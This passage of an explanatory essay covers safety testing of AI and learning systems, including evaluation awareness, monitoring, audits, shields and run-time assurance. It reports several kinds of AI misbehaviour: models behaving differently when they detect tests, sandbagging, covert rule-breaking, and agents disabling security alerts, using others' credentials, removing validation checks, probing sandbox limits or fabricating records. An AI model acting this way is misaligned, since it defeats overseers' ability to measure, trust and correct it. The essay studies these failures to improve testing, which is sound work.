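without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. Estimating the actual death rate to within 20% is much harder. It takes about $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths, and at the human rate these would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

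Testers can learn faster from more common events. Kalra and Paddock put reported crashes at about 190 per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that a car matches that rate. But crashes are only a proxy for deaths. A car could complete those miles without a crash and still be unable to recognise a pedestrian lying in the road, because it might never have encountered one.

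This reasoning assumes, in the testers' favour, that their trials have the same mix of situations as real use, that they notice every failure, and that the system doesn't change afterwards, since a new version strictly needs new trials. It also assumes that no attacker is searching for failures. If a chatbot fails only on one strange phrase, ordinary users may trigger the failure once in a billion conversations, but an attacker who finds the phrase can trigger it every time.

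### When the search selects against the check

The $3/n$ bound applies to a system that testers picked without regard to how it would do on the test. An optimisation process produces many candidates, and the people running it don't pick one at random.

Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidates, and 100 of them exploit a flaw that raises their scores above those of all the honest ones. A separate check then catches 95 of the 100 exploits and passes every honest candidate. Five of the 9,905 survivors are exploits, so a survivor drawn at random would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being an exploit. But the engineers release the survivor with the highest score, which is one of the five, so they release an exploit just as they would have without the check.

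The check would have to catch all 100. If it caught each exploit independently with the same probability $d$, the chance that none got through would be $d^{100}$:

| Share of exploits that the check catches | Chance that no exploit survives |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.95% | 95% |

A longer search makes this worse, because it finds more exploits. But the check probably doesn't catch or miss each exploit independently. When all 100 exploits use the same flaw in one simulator, a check may remove all of them if it targets that flaw and will remove none if it doesn't.

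The 95 rejected candidates are more useful here than the survivors because they reveal a flaw in the score. The sensible response is to repair the score and search again instead of releasing the best remaining candidate. But if engineers run the same check on twenty versions and keep adjusting the training until one passes, they have in effect added the check to the objective, and a pass is weaker evidence than it was the first time. They need other checks that have played no part in their decisions.

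Charles Ofria saw a population evolve around a check. He wanted to know how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time, evolve to withstand harmful mutations. To study this separately, he had to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Each time a mutation occurred, his system paused, moved the mutant to an isolated test environment and measured its replication rate. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

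Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Lehman and colleagues explain that Ofria had been using the same inputs in every test. Evolution had produced organisms that stopped replicating when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test and replicated quickly everywhere else. These programs could not want to pass a test or understand what one was, but the system deleted the mutants that replicated quickly in the test and so left those that did so only outside it.

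Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the main environment. This helped, but the rates continued to climb. Organisms could speed up their replication by performing certain tasks, and the new survivors performed them only some of the time. An organism that performs a task with probability $q$ passes one test with probability $1-q$, and it still gets the benefit a fraction $q$ of the time later in its life or in its offspring's lives. Repeating the test only partly solves the problem. With ten tests per mutant, an organism with $q = 0.5$ would pass about once in a thousand attempts, but one with $q = 0.1$ would pass 35% of the time and keep a smaller advantage.

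Ofria's successful repair was to track replication rates along each line of descent and remove, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. This did not depend on the isolated test. He could do it safely because an organism that briefly replicated too fast hurt nobody.

### Inputs outside the tested range

Ofria could at least copy the real distribution of inputs into his test, but testers often don't know that their inputs are missing something. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were meant to learn, within their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no internal connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by reversing its last result. Such a network behaves exactly like one that recognises poison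 on alternating sequences. The researchers could tell the two apart only by putting the objects in random order.

*The Off-Support Barrier* (Watanabe, 2026) presents this kind of ambiguity as a theorem about learning. Let $q$ be the distribution of the data and $p(\cdot \mid w)$ the behaviour of a model with weights $w$. The *support* of $q$ is, roughly, the set of inputs that the data can contain. Two settings of the weights are equivalent, written $w_+ \sim_q w_-$, if the two models behave identically on the support, ignoring inputs of total probability zero. Let $B$ be a safety property that depends on behaviour on inputs outside the support, which an adversary might choose. Proposition 1 states that $B$ is not a function of the equivalence class, so one of two equivalent models can be safe while the other is not.

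The proof, which is only a sketch, is that equivalent models give the data the same likelihood, so the data can never be evidence for one over the other. Only an assumption made beforehand, such as a Bayesian prior over the weights, can provide a reason to prefer one.

This is correct for any model flexible enough to have such a pair, and close to true by definition. The sketch asserts that a pair exists, however, and for some models none does. Two straight lines that agree at two points agree everywhere. Watanabe later offers a way to count the missing flexibility. Let $J_S$ be the matrix that records how the outputs on supported inputs respond to a small change in each weight, and $J_X$ the same matrix for all inputs. The difference

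$$\operatorname{rank} J_X - \operatorname{rank} J_S$$

counts the independent ways of changing the weights that alter behaviour outside the support and leave it alone inside. Watanabe says this number is generally positive for models with more parameters than the data can pin down. That is plausible for large networks, but the paper argues it in a phrase without a proof, and a positive count still doesn't show that any of the changes would make a safe model unsafe.

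The paper draws a stronger conclusion in Corollary 2, that reweighting the existing data is "provably ineffective" on $B$, for example by giving rare cases more weight. Only data from outside the old support could help. A small example shows that this goes too far. Take the model

$$f(x) = a + bx + c\max(0, x-5)$$

and three data points, with targets 0, 1 and 4 at $x = 0$, 1 and 2. The parameter $c$ has no effect on the data, so models with different values of $c$ are equivalent in Watanabe's sense and disagree at $x = 10$. Now train by least squares from $c = 0$, which training will never change. With equal weights on the three points, the model's output at $x = 10$ is about 19.7. With nearly all the weight on the first two, it is about 10. If any output above 15 is unsafe, the reweighting has made an unsafe model safe without extending the support at all.

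That was luck. Nothing in the data showed that 10 was the better answer, and a different reweighting could have done damage. So Watanabe has a good argument that reweighting adds nothing to what the data shows about which models are safe, just as no weighting could make up for a simulator without dogs. But the argument doesn't show that reweighting leaves the trained model's safety unchanged.

According to Corollary 3, a prior strong enough to enforce $B$ must already separate the safe models from their unsafe equivalents, so designing the prior is as hard as specifying $B$. This is true of a prior that guarantees safety, but a general preference for simple behaviour might make safe models more likely without anyone having specified $B$. Corollary 4 relies on Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for all possible programs. The question is decidable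 for a fixed network, but answering it can take an impractical amount of computing in the worst case. Neither corollary rules out proving that a particular program is safe, which is sometimes possible with the readable programs AlphaEvolve produces.

Watanabe's Proposition 5 concerns safety proofs for neural networks. If a calculation bounds the output for every input in a region, and the whole bound lies on the safe side, then the network is safe throughout that region. One bad input is enough to prove it unsafe. Suppose outputs above 0.3 are unsafe and the function is $x - x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. A crude bound takes the largest $x$, which is 1, and subtracts the smallest $x^2$, which is 0. The result, 1, is above 0.3, so it doesn't show whether the function is safe. If we cut the range into twenty equal pieces and bound each one the same way, no bound exceeds 0.3, which proves the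 function safe for every input in the range. A million random trials without a failure would only have limited the failure rate to three in a million. In Watanabe's own test on a small network, the first bound was too loose to decide, and splitting the region into 31 boxes proved the network safe.

The mathematics of Proposition 5 is standard and looks right. Watanabe also wrote it out for Lean, a program that checks proofs, but did not run the check. To use the method, someone has to state the region and the unsafe outputs exactly. This is possible for "the brake command stays below this value" but much harder for "the agent doesn't mislead its user".

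The sound part of the paper implies that ordinary test results on some inputs can't by themselves rule out a failure on others. Because it is a theorem about what is possible, it doesn't show how likely such a failure is, and trained networks often do behave sensibly on new inputs.

### Tests that differ from use

A model may also respond differently to a test than to the real situation it imitates, even if the inputs look similar to the testers. This may happen because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. By 2025, researchers at the MATS training programme and Apollo Research had shown that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use far better than chance, although they guessed "test" too often, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*.

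Newer models seem to be better at recognising tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a judging model examine records of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states during audits. The judging model found that Claude treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. Without that, it's hard to know whether to trust a good result more or less.

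OpenAI measured the direction of the gap between its own agents' behaviour in evaluations and in production (real use). In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. They measured the gap by comparing how often a model chose well in the evaluation with how often it chose well when a similar decision came up in production. The evaluation was a set of tasks about respecting warnings. According to Infobae, whose account of the study gives the following figures, the production cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

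All six models respected warnings less in the test than in production, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of production cases.

A model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to matter more than whether it suspects that it is being tested. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The overall rate was 46.1%. The confusion could arise because an agent might find a note in a folder telling it not to delete the files. The agent should obey the note if it is a genuine warning, but if it takes the note for a planted instruction,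 it will think it should ignore it.

Those percentages alone can't show that the guess caused the behaviour, because some warnings may have been clearer than others, so that models both recognised the purpose of the test and respected the warning. When Hsu and Arnesen told the agent only that it was being evaluated, they found no significant change. Telling it the correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong objective lowered it. This is good evidence that beliefs about the objective can change the result. It is weaker evidence that they explain the whole gap, although the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

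Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases only approximately match the production cases and that six models is a small sample. The matching problem seems more serious to me. Test designers usually choose hard cases, and if the warnings in Codex records were easier to interpret than those in the tests, some of the gap would appear even in a model that never detected a test. The six models are also presumably related, since they all ran in one company's product.

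In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models against covert actions such as lying and secretly breaking rules. For one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. The training also led to more explicit mentions in the models' reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became more frequent when the researchers removed these mentions and rarer when they added them, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests.

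peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried something similar on two Anthropic models with a task that invited cheating. One version of the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice did this in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The result need not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because a line about measuring behaviour also hints at what the test is for.

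The effect also depends on what training has rewarded. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the internet when the request looked ordinary. It complied when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. A safety test with an obvious grader would have overstated how dangerous the model was in ordinary conversation, but testing it only in ordinary conversation would have missed that it could comply with such requests.

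The true failure rate in use may be lower or higher than the measured rate, depending on the model and the test, so testers can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a standard amount from the score. A model could also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic suggests in its 2026 risk report that a misaligned model might do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring.

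### Combining tests, monitoring and audits

One remedy is to build the test from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes anonymised conversations from a recent release, keeps the opening of each and has the new model continue from there. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used this method to predict how often the model would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, and it registered the predictions so that nobody could adjust them once the real frequencies were known. It reports that realistic context seems to reduce evaluation awareness considerably. Unlike a collection of hand-picked hard cases, the sample also follows the real mix of conversations, which the $3/n$ bound requires.

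Agents are harder to test in this way because they use tools. A new model may run a command that the old one never ran, so the records contain no reply to it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes using a separate language model to invent the reply, based on the recorded tool calls and a snapshot of the code. Small inconsistencies in these replies can reveal that the environment is artificial. This is another example of the reality gap, but here the model being tested may notice the gap and change its behaviour.

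OpenAI describes three sources of evidence that it uses together. The simplest is a fixed set of tests for known problems, such as agents that get round restrictions or mislead users about obstacles, which lets the company compare one model with the next. Despite the gap Hsu and Arnesen found, models that scored better on the test of warnings also tended to do better in production, so a test can be badly wrong about the rate of failure and still rank models usefully. But fixed tests only cover problems that somebody has thought of, as OpenAI learned from the flattering GPT-4o update.

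OpenAI also monitors models during training and in use, including by its own staff. This covers a wider range of real tasks and can reveal failures that nobody would have written a test for. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Monitoring gives the actual failure rate only if the monitors work well. If a monitor catches a share $s$ of failures, $n$ uses without an alarm put an upper bound of about $3/(sn)$ on the failure rate. If the monitor misses half of all failures, three million uses without an alarm are still compatible with 2,000 failures per billion uses. OpenAI notes that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect, and this kind of monitoring detects them only after they have affected someone.

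To find failures that are too rare or too serious to wait for, OpenAI runs auditor agents with a lot of computing power. An auditor changes the task or the environment, watches what the model does and adapts its next attempt. OpenAI says that such audits have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. The audits use optimisation to search for failures instead of waiting for a random sample to contain one, so their results can't show how often those failures occur. OpenAI acknowledges that what an audit finds depends on the auditor's methods, access and resources. An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because a better auditor might have found a failure.

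The three methods cover some of each other's gaps. An audit can find a failure that monitoring would probably miss for months, and monitoring can then show how often it occurs. But a sufficiently capable model may recognise that it is being tested, both in the fixed test and in the auditor's invented environment.

OpenAI also turns audit findings into new fixed tests, and it did the same with failures from real use in July 2026, after it paused internal deployment of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI says that improving a model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in production, which is better evidence than the test scores alone. But the company has used the tests to choose what to change, so the next model's scores on them will need to be checked against failures that had no part in its training.

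## Exploring where mistakes have real costs

Tests and audits evaluate a model that has already been trained, so they can't prevent the mistakes a robot makes while learning in a real office, where its early attempts are the most likely to go wrong. A better objective doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a cleaning robot gains one point for each mess it removes and loses a thousand for each vase it breaks, and these numbers exactly match what people in the office care about. At first, nothing in the robot's controller connects the penalty with the vase on the shelf or with the sweep of the mop that will knock it off. Lehman points out that the robot may have to break a vase before it learns to avoid them.

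The problem is worst in *model-free* reinforcement learning, where the learner adjusts its behaviour directly from rewards and builds no model of what its actions will do. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) explains that such a learner will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. The paper defines a catastrophic action as one that the person overseeing the learner finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For a car learning to drive, hitting a pedestrian even once would be catastrophic, while driving too slowly for weeks would not.

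### Where knowledge of danger comes from

Lehman's three sources of knowledge about danger are an accurate world model, labelled examples and an overseer. He says only that learning "seemingly" requires one of them, and a few other sources might belong on the list.

Barrington proposes absolute prohibitions, which rule out certain acts however much value they promise. He argues that an exploring system would lose very little by following them, because the forbidden acts are so unlikely to be the best ones that there is little point in learning about them. But a robot with a rule against injuring people still needs some way to tell which of its movements would injure someone, and the rule doesn't provide one.

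Barrington's version also needs a threshold for how much risk counts as a violation, since a robot that isn't allowed to take any risk can't move. He rounds the expected violation, so that very small risks become zero. If the rounding is to the nearest hundredth of a death, an act with a 0.4% chance of killing someone rounds to zero, but a thousand such acts would kill about four people. Barrington sees this problem and suggests finer rounding for an agent that has already taken some risk. Any learner that makes thousands of trials needs a similar limit on its total risk.

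Taking small, cautious steps is a better candidate. A doctor can start from a dose that the patient tolerates, change it slightly and see what happens. She relies on a safe starting point and on the belief that a slightly different dose has a slightly different effect. She does this without an accurate model of the patient, labelled examples of every bad reaction, or anyone standing by to stop her. This method isn't on Lehman's list, so the list is incomplete. His broader point still holds, because the doctor's belief about doses is also knowledge that somebody brought to the problem. Even an animal's fear of heights, which Lehman counts among nature's "hard-won" solutions, presumably evolved through the deaths of many of its ancestors.

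### Two ways to define safe exploration

Researchers usually describe a learner's situation as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward $r$ for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. The *constrained* version adds a cost $c$, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a limit $d$. The task is to find a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

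$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

The separate limit stops the robot from offsetting collisions by cleaning more. With a single score that gave one point per mess cleaned and deducted a thousand for a broken vase, cleaning 1,001 extra messes would outweigh breaking the vase.

In this standard form, however, the limit applies only to the policy that the search ends with. A learner could collide a hundred thousand times on the way to a policy that satisfies it. For safe exploration, every policy that the learner uses has to satisfy the limit, including the first. The limit also concerns an average, and designers may want to cap the chance that anything unacceptable happens during the whole of learning:

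$$P(\text{at least one catastrophe in } T \text{ actions}) \le \delta.$$

If $T$ is 10,000 and $\delta$ is 5%, the risk per action can be at most about five in a million. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need nearly 600,000 trials without a failure, almost sixty times the number of actions the learner will ever take.

The other definition comes from optimisation, where each trial is a complete candidate $x$, such as a drug dose or a set of controller settings. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, write the problem as

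$$\max_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(x) \le 0, \quad s_j(x) \ge h_j.$$

The $g_i$ are *feasibility constraints* and the $s_j$ are *safety functions* with thresholds $h_j$. The two look alike on paper, but they apply at different times. A search may try a lens 20 metres thick and throw it away, because a limit on thickness is a feasibility constraint and only the final answer has to meet it. A safety constraint has to hold at every trial $x_t$, because the harm comes from trying the candidate. Often the safety function is the objective itself, and the condition becomes

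$$f(x_t) \ge h \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Kim and colleagues add a budget for failures. The budget may be fairly large if a failure only crashes an expensive simulation, but it is zero where a person could die. The learner may also get less information from a failure than from a success. For example, when a robot breaks in the middle of a trial, its builders learn that they exceeded a safety limit but have no measurement of how far.

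A system that moves about needs safe routes between states as well as safe states. A robot may be safe at the bottom of a steep ramp but unable to climb out. Kim and colleagues therefore also require *reachability*, meaning that the learner can get to a state without passing through an unsafe one, and *returnability*, meaning that it can then get back to a known safe state.

### SafeOpt and its assumed slope

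*Bayesian optimisation* is a search method for problems where each trial is slow or expensive. It fits a statistical model, usually a *Gaussian process*, to the results so far, which gives each untried setting a predicted value and a margin of uncertainty. A standard version next tries the setting whose predicted value plus margin is highest, so it often tries settings about which it has little information. This is efficient, but unacceptable if one bad trial could hurt somebody. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced an algorithm for such cases, called SafeOpt. One application was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a poor choice could be painful.

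SafeOpt starts from at least one setting that people already know to be safe. It also needs a number $L$, the most that $f$ can change for each unit of change in the setting. If a trial at $x'$ gave the value $f(x')$, the algorithm certifies every setting $x$ for which

$$f(x') - L\,|x - x'| \ge h.$$

Suppose a stimulator has a dial from 0 to 100, a patient's score must never fall below $h = 4$, and the score changes by at most 2 per unit of the dial. If setting 50 gives a score of 10, the score must stay at 4 or above within three units of 50, so SafeOpt classifies the settings from 47 to 53 as safe.

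SafeOpt then considers the certified settings that might be the best and those that might, with a good result, extend the certified range. From these, it tries the one whose score is most uncertain. In this example that is an end of the range, such as 53, where the score could be anything from 4 to 16. Suppose the trial at 53 gives 8. The safe range then extends two units to 55, since $8 - 2 \times 2 = 4$. In practice the measurements contain noise, so SafeOpt uses the lower end of the margin of error instead of the measured value. If the true score could be as low as 7, the range extends only to 54.5.

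All this depends on the assumed slope. If the true score can change by 4 per unit, the score at 53 could have been $10 - 4 \times 3 = -2$. The trial would have shown that the assumption was wrong, but only after the patient had felt the effects. A more cautious designer who assumed a slope of 4 could certify only settings 49 to 51 after the first trial, and would need many more sessions to explore the dial. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises most methods of this kind because such an assumption adds a critical number that someone has to choose.

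Still, an uncertain slope is much better than none. Kim and colleagues describe an evolutionary method from 2009 that gives each new candidate the safety label of its nearest tested neighbour. After the trials at 50 and 53, the method would label setting 60 safe, even though the score there could be as low as $-6$ under the assumed slope of 2.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, SafeOpt never makes an unsafe trial and eventually comes within a chosen distance of the best setting that it can safely reach. The proof assumes the slope bound, a bound $B$ on the complexity of $f$, limited noise and a safe start. It also needs very wide margins of $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations on each side, where

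$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$$

and $\gamma_t$ (unrelated to the discount factor) measures how much $t$ trials can reveal about the function. With $\gamma_t = 1$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the margin at the first trial is at least 90 standard deviations. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used a version of SafeOpt to tune the controllers of small flying robots, with $\beta$ set to 2, so the margins were no wider than two standard deviations. That is a sensible engineering choice, but the theorem doesn't cover it. This version also dispensed with the slope bound and relied on the Gaussian process alone to say which settings were safe. The designers then have to trust its assumptions about smoothness instead.

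The best setting SafeOpt can safely reach may be far from the best setting overall. If the score dips below the safety threshold of 4 around setting 60 and rises to 20 at setting 75, SafeOpt will never try 75. With a single dial, any result high enough to certify 75 as safe would also certify every setting in between, including the unsafe ones around 60. Sui and colleagues accept this limit and argue that no safe method with the same information could do better. The compromise is probably right for a patient, but safe exploration can permanently miss a solution that an unsafe search would have found quickly.

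### A person who blocks the action

Most of what a robot or a game-playing program does can't be reduced to a single adjustable setting, so Saunders and colleagues placed a person between the learner and its environment. At each step, the person saw the current state and the action the learner proposed. If the action would have been catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one and the learner received a penalty.

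They tried this on three Atari games. Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so they counted certain events as catastrophes, such as letting the paddle go near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, or dying on the first level of Road Runner. Two of the researchers oversaw the first 4.5 hours of training, watching every frame of a slowed-down game. They then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate their decisions, and it oversaw another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed. To avoid missing a catastrophe, they could start with a Blocker that stopped far too many actions and relax it until the learner could learn the game.

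In Pong and Space Invaders, the learner played well and caused no catastrophes, while a learner without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. In Road Runner, the rate of deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, which would still be far too many if the deaths were real. The dangers there were more varied, and the learner found situations that the Blocker misjudged. Ofria's digital organisms got past their test in much the same way.

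The researchers also tried a learner that received large penalties for catastrophes but whose actions nobody blocked. It never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, they traced this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning overwrites old. As the learner avoided the forbidden zone, it forgot what it had learned about the zone and had to go back in to learn it again. So a learner that has behaved well for a long time may still need its Blocker.

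The main obstacle was the amount of human labour required. A person who judged ten actions a second would need about 2,800 hours to oversee the 100 million steps that such a learner might take. The Blocker removes most of that work, but it has to learn from examples of catastrophes, which may be rare. If it needs a thousand examples and the learner proposes one catastrophic action an hour, someone has to watch for a thousand hours. Saunders and colleagues estimated that other Atari games would take years of human time. Their method also requires an environment slow enough for a person to react. They tested only catastrophes that the overseer could prevent at the last moment, but some, like the loss of a chess game, can become unavoidable many moves earlier.

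The learning algorithms in those experiments are now dated, but researchers have continued with the idea. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) and *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) both cite Saunders and colleagues and train the learner from a person's interventions. The work on mobile robots extends the approach well beyond Atari, though a person still has to be there to intervene. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a more conventional routine, in which people first operate the system by hand to record good behaviour and early controllers then collect more varied data. It says that doing this safely may require special test ranges or very accurate simulations, so the practical advice for many machines is still to build a better sandbox.

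The timing of oversight matters as much as the labour involved. In OpenAI's September escape, the reviewer responded quickly to an alert, but the model had already acted. The overseers in the Atari experiments judged each action before it took effect.

### Shields

A *shield* is a program that calculates which actions are unsafe and blocks them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) derive a shield from an exact statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment, which can leave out anything irrelevant to safety.

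In one example, a water tank's level must stay between 1 and 9 litres. An open valve lets in 2 litres a minute, and the building uses from 0 to 1 litre a minute. To protect the pump, the valve must stay open for at least three minutes once it opens. A learner controls the valve and tries to save electricity.

To build the shield, a program first marks every level below 1 or above 9 as forbidden. It then marks any situation in which every available action could lead to a marked one. For example, it marks a tank at 8 litres whose valve must stay open for another minute, because the level could reach 10. It also marks a tank at 6 litres whose valve must stay open for two more minutes, because after one minute the level could be 8. The program repeats this until it finds nothing new to mark. While the learner runs, the shield replaces any action that could lead to a marked situation.

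In this case the shield never lets the valve open when the tank holds more than 3 litres, because three minutes could add 6 litres. A simpler guard that checked only one minute ahead would let it open at 7 litres, and a minute later the overflow might be unavoidable. The shield also opens the valve before the level can fall below 1 litre. Between those limits the learner can experiment freely, such as by filling the tank when electricity is cheap, and the water stays within bounds even during its first random actions.

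This is Lehman's accurate model of the world, but it only has to be accurate about the danger. If a pipe bursts and the building draws 3 litres a minute, the shield may leave the valve closed with 2 litres in the tank, which will then run dry. The calculation also has to cover every combination of the things it tracks. That is easy for a tank, but a robot in a crowded office has far more combinations, and nobody has an exact definition of "don't upset the visitors" to start from.

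### Run-time assurance

Engineers often can't calculate which actions of a complicated controller are safe, but they can build a simple controller that they trust. In *run-time assurance*, a trusted monitor switches control to this simple backup when the untrusted controller nears a safety limit. The best-known form is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

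Engineers start with the backup, which for a cleaning robot might only brake. They then work out the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the backup can still prevent harm. The learned controller drives the robot, and at short intervals the monitor checks whether the robot would still be in this region at the next check even if the learned controller behaved as badly as possible until then. If not, the backup takes over at once. The monitor can return control to the learned controller when the robot is well inside the region again.

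Suppose the robot approaches a wall at 2 metres a second and the backup can slow it by 2 metres a second every second. It needs $2^2/(2 \times 2) = 1$ metre to stop. But switching to the backup when the wall is 1 metre away can be too late, because the robot keeps moving between the monitor's checks. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the learned controller can accelerate by 1 metre a second every second, the robot may travel another 0.205 metres and reach 2.1 metres a second before the next check. It then needs 1.10 metres to stop, so the monitor has to switch to the backup when the wall is about 1.31 metres away.

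The engineers in this example never have to analyse the learned controller, even if it is a neural network with millions of weights that changed overnight. This is one reason the design appeals to people who want aircraft controllers to adapt in flight. The engineers' guarantee covers collisions with the wall but not whether the floor gets clean.

Whether the backup works also depends on the brakes. If someone has just mopped the floor and the robot slows only half as quickly, a backup that takes over at 1.31 metres will hit the wall at nearly 1.2 metres a second. A monitor that classifies a glass wall as open space won't switch to the backup at all. The National Academies note that safety engineers routinely add such safeguards, but that these may not fully address a learned component's recognition failures. A cleaning robot can safely stop, but some machines, such as an aircraft at 10,000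 metres, have no simple safe action.

A learner may also come to rely on the backup. If takeovers carry no penalty, the robot can learn to speed towards walls and let the brakes stop it, so that it routinely uses a device meant for emergencies. This is presumably why designers often combine blocking with a penalty, as Saunders and colleagues did.

### Google's cooling controller

Google's data centres have used several of these safeguards together. From 2016, software from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and human operators decided whether to use them. By 2018 the software was choosing the settings itself. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao describe the system in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018).

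Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system picks the combination that should use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. It sends this choice to the data centre, where the local control system checks it again before carrying it out. The system also estimates its confidence in each action and discards those that score low. Operators can take over at any time, and if something goes wrong, control returns to the rules that ran the plant before.

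By Google's own figures, the controller was 12% more efficient than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% more efficient after nine months, measured by the energy used for a given amount of cooling. Cooling is only part of a data centre's electricity use. The operators had confined the controller to a narrower range than the equipment could handle, giving up some savings for reliability.

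Google's controller avoids uncertain actions, whereas SafeOpt tries the most uncertain setting within the range it has certified, because it learns most there. Avoiding uncertain actions makes each decision safer but slows the discovery of anything new. Google's controller could work this way because it started with years of records from human operators. A controller for a new kind of plant would have no such records, so it would have to accept more uncertain actions or learn very little.

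The task also made mistakes easier to catch and correct. Temperatures in a large building change slowly, sensors measured the dangerous quantity directly, and the old control system was a tested backup. A language-model agent that sends messages and edits files usually has none of these advantages.

### Predicting what a language-model agent will do

Several groups have tried to make up for such agents' lack of foresight by adding another language model. Before the agent acts, this *world model* predicts the consequences, and a guard uses the prediction to decide whether to allow the action. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this works.

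The experiments used four models as agents on two benchmarks, one covering office-style digital work with rules about access and information, the other simulated household tasks. Each agent worked under three conditions. In the first, it acted without any external prediction. In the second, it could choose when to consult the world model and was free to ignore the answer. In the third, it had to submit each eligible action to a guard, which could block the action and ask for another. In the main experiments, the same model served as both agent and predictor. The table gives the results for digital work on scales from 0 to 100, where a higher safety score means fewer or less serious violations.

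| Agent | Safety, no prediction | Safety, optional | Safety, enforced | Completion, no prediction | Completion, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Optional advice did little good. It lowered the safety score for two of the agents, and they consulted the world model in at most 47% of tasks. After a consultation they nearly always changed their next action, but the share of recorded corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0% and 20%.

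The enforced guard raised the safety score of all four agents, a better result than the paper's title suggests. The gains for Qwen and GLM are large, but the smaller ones may be chance. Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen without prediction three times and got safety scores of 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8, so a change of two or three points is weak evidence of an effect.

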